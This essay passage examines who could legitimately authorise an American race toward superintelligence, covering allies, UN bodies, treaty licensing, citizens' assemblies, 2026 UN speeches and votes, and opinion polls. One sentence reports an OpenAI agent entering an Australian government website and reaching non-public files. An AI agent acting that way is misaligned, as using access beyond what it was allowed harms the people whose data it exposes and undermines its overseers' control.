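The United States could ask its allies to approve the race. The 32 members of NATO have just under a billion people, about 12 per cent of humanity, and an alliance that also included India, Brazil, Japan and a few others might represent a third. Allied governments could also send their own experts to test American models, which would give voters in those countries a judgement that doesn't come from the companies.

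But allies share much of America's interest in staying ahead of China, so their approval would be weak evidence that the risk is fair to people outside the alliance. They might also refuse. In September 2026 the leaders of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and several other NATO members signed a call for tighter control of the most advanced AI.

### The Security Council

All UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so its approval would have more legal force than an alliance's. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

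The United States and China can each veto resolutions of the UN Security Council, so the Council could not authorise an American race against China unless China allowed it. The only project that both countries are likely to approve is one that both could supervise, and a state that joined it would have largely given up racing. The Council also can't forbid a race that either country wants. It represents the people at risk poorly, since no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat.

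### The General Assembly

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly can't compel a state to slow its AI development, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, but a vote could show that most governments object. That would make it hard for Washington to claim that other countries were content.

The UN General Assembly's permission would count for less than its objection. The 97 least populous countries are a majority of its members but have less than 5 per cent of the world's people. Even a majority that represented most of humanity would be accepting a risk of death on behalf of the minority that voted against.

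### A new treaty body

Governments could create a body to license the most dangerous training runs. The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, already does something similar for the deep seabed, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the "common heritage of mankind". It decides who may explore there for minerals. Its power over a shared resource is perhaps a precedent for licensing risks that fall on everyone.

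A treaty body would get its authority from the states that joined, and it could hire inspectors and set limits in advance. But it could bind only its members. The United States never joined the seabed treaty, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. The powers with the most to lose from an AI licensing body could likewise stay out, and those that joined would argue over whether it should decide by majority or unanimous vote.

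### A worldwide vote or a citizens' assembly

A world referendum would come closest to asking everyone. No organisation could run one at present, and many governments would not allow an honest campaign or count. Children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote, and if 60 per cent of voters accepted the risk, the other 40 per cent would still face it.

A citizens' assembly is more practical. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change online before the UN summit in Glasgow. A similar group could spend weeks hearing evidence about misalignment and Chinese dominance, and its verdict would be the best available estimate of what informed people would accept. But its members would be unelected, and a hundred people chosen by lot can't consent to risking everyone else's lives. Their verdict would carry more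 authority if governments had promised beforehand to put it to a vote.

### Do autocracies speak for their people?

Americans may object that many of the governments in these bodies don't represent their own people. Belarus and North Korea vote in the General Assembly, but whether they grant or refuse permission is almost no evidence of what their citizens want.

But the American government doesn't speak for North Koreans either. Even if the lack of elections means Pyongyang can't decide for them, it doesn't give Washington the right to. And the objection doesn't apply to countries such as Norway, Ghana and Uruguay, whose voters choose their governments and would also be at risk.

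An unelected government also has a weaker claim to accept a risk for its people than to refuse one. A ruler who accepts a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for cheap chips is risking lives he has no right to risk. A ruler who refuses usually leaves his people as safe as they were. The exception is a ruler who refuses on Beijing's behalf, when his people would be better off if China lost. An authorising body could deal with both problems by requiring two majorities, one of all its members and one of those that hold free elections.

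### What governments told the UN

No government asked for anyone's authorisation at the UN's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, but many said what they wanted. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The clearest objection to the risk came on 21 September, just before the debate, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), where "frontier" means the most advanced. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. They asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious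 incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify them and call states together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

The institution would convene governments, not license laboratories. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement binds nobody and doesn't say what the levels of capability would be. It also doesn't openly ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Still, Kenya's elected president signed it, and anyone who claims that Kenyans would accept the risk for the sake of American victory now has to explain why. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the first list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain,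 France, Japan or India.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further than the statement. He called for "responsible pacing" of AI development and an international framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. According to ITWeb, he compared the task to the Cold War, when rivals created ways to avoid misunderstandings and catastrophe. But the secretary-general serves the member states and can't commit any of them.

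In his speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. He promised to watch the technology closely and keep the American lead over China. He also likened people who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who warned about global warming, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

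### The Security Council's meeting

The day after Trump's speech, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI more generally in 2023 and 2024.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told representatives of other countries that the US government's main responsibility is to make sure superintelligence benefits "our citizens" and protects their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. This is the national version of the case for racing, though he also offered allies and partners a share of the benefits.

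He also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and argued that the UN should help countries build their own expertise instead of setting up a global regulator, The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. His warning about officials who write rules in ignorance is reasonable, but if nobody understands the technology well enough to regulate it, that is also a reason to doubt that its developers can control it.

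Fu Cong, China's ambassador, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for all humanity. He wanted better regulation, emergency plans and cross-border cooperation. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he also wanted developing countries to have more say, with the UN as the main channel, and invited them to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China has set up in Shanghai.

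He complained mostly about American control of the technology. At another Council debate in November, he again backed the UN's role and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Neither speech, as reported, included an offer to slow Chinese development. Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN while Washington is certain to block any strong measure.

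Britain and France took a middle position. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the AI executives' warnings "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. But a day earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had told the Assembly that a race to build the most advanced models was already under way and that France intended to take part. France therefore has a stake in the race as well as a veto in the Council.

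Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose companies are in the race, also addressed the Council. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them. Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* reported that he also said no company or country should be able to use the most powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Altman was arguing against rule by laboratories, but his reasoning also counts against a single government deciding for the world.

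While the Council met, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. Australia had signed the call for control two days earlier and, unlike most countries that complained, was objecting partly to something that had already happened to it.

### A share of the benefits, or less of the risk?

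Many developing countries had other concerns. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their being given rules they had little part in writing. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, thought well-governed AI could improve public services but feared dependence on foreign technology. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried that AI would deepen inequality.

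These governments have good reasons to want AI. The Straits Times reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that, in the right circumstances, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over a decade. A racing state could meet this demand by sharing its models, and countries that wanted nothing else might then tolerate the race. But cheap access to a model would not address a government's objection that the race could kill everyone.

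Congo's demand to help write the rules lies in between. A country might use a say in the rules to insist on safer AI or to bargain for data centres, so we can't tell from Wagner's words whether Congo would accept the risk. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil combined the complaints, accusing a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the Assembly's debate, said many delegations had asked who benefits from AI and who bears the risks.

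The 128 speeches undermine the idea that other countries have silently accepted racing, though they can't all be counted as objections to it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe", which is hard to interpret as consent.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, thinks governments can do more than speak. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he urges every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and shut unsafe companies out of its market. Even countries that can't authorise or forbid the race can deny these companies revenue. A ban by one small country would cost a company little, but a ban by the European Union might change its behaviour.

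### The vote in November

In late November a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, and does not cover military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian technology site CNews reports 42. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

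China, India and Brazil voted for the draft, according to the Russian outlet 72news, citing the news agency TASS. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a defence against domination by a few countries and corporations. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Norway also voted against it, although it had helped to launch the September call. The European Union objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on the substance had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next dialogue.

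A government could therefore want strict control of AI and vote no, or want cheap technology and vote yes. The vote is weak evidence about the risk itself, but it shows how the Assembly might handle a real request for authorisation. Only 79 of its 193 members backed a non-binding text, and the countries most worried about losing control of AI voted differently from many of those most worried about being left behind.

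### What the public thinks

Governments can misjudge their people, so defenders and critics of racing both cite opinion polls. The most useful poll question for this purpose includes a trade-off. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to strengthen America's position in technology, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

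Most people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two answers are compatible, since someone can want the United States to lead without accepting any risk to get there. But the question about rules mentioned only slower development, not a permanent Chinese victory. A fair test would mention China in the question for half the respondents, leave it out for the other half, and compare the answers.

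Campaigners have asked about superintelligence more directly. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute ran in the autumn of 2025, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors wanted such results, and it is easy to agree with "proven safe" when the question mentions no downside to waiting.

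There is less evidence about public opinion in China. In the 2025 edition of an international survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. People who trust AI may be less willing to slow it down, but this is a guess, because these figures measure only trust. People in China may also be wary of criticising a technology that their government promotes.

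The most telling evidence about bystanders is whom they trust. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including Kenya, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. An American claim to act as the world's trustee looks weak when most people in most of these countries don't trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, though defenders of racing can point out that it did better than China.

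Pollsters seldom ask how large a chance of extinction people would accept, and the answers might not mean much. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found in 2019 that such judgements shift easily. They asked people to compare a disaster that kills 80 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was a greater loss than the step from no deaths to 80 per cent. When told to suppose that survivors would go on to have a very long and much better future, about three quarters did. A government could therefore make the public more or less tolerant of the risk by choosing what to mention.

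### Asking for public support first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

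The signatures show that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but they don't measure public opinion, because only supporters sign. The statement's demand for strong public support is more interesting, because it makes approval a condition of going ahead and puts the burden of winning it on whoever wants to build. But the statement doesn't define "public" or "strong". If only Americans count, Kenyans get no say, and if everyone counts, somebody must decide how to ask them, which leads back to the assemblies and referendums discussed above.

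No poll can authorise the race. A woman in Nairobi who tells an interviewer that she would accept some risk to stop China has not given anyone permission to risk her life, let alone her neighbour's. Polls still matter because officials without authorisation tend to claim that people would consent, and that claim is partly a prediction that pollsters can test. They could give a few thousand Kenyans estimates of the risks of racing and of not racing, then ask which policy they prefer. A large majority for racing would considerably strengthen the racing state's case. A government that claims people would consent but never runs the survey is asking them to trust a guess that serves its own interests.
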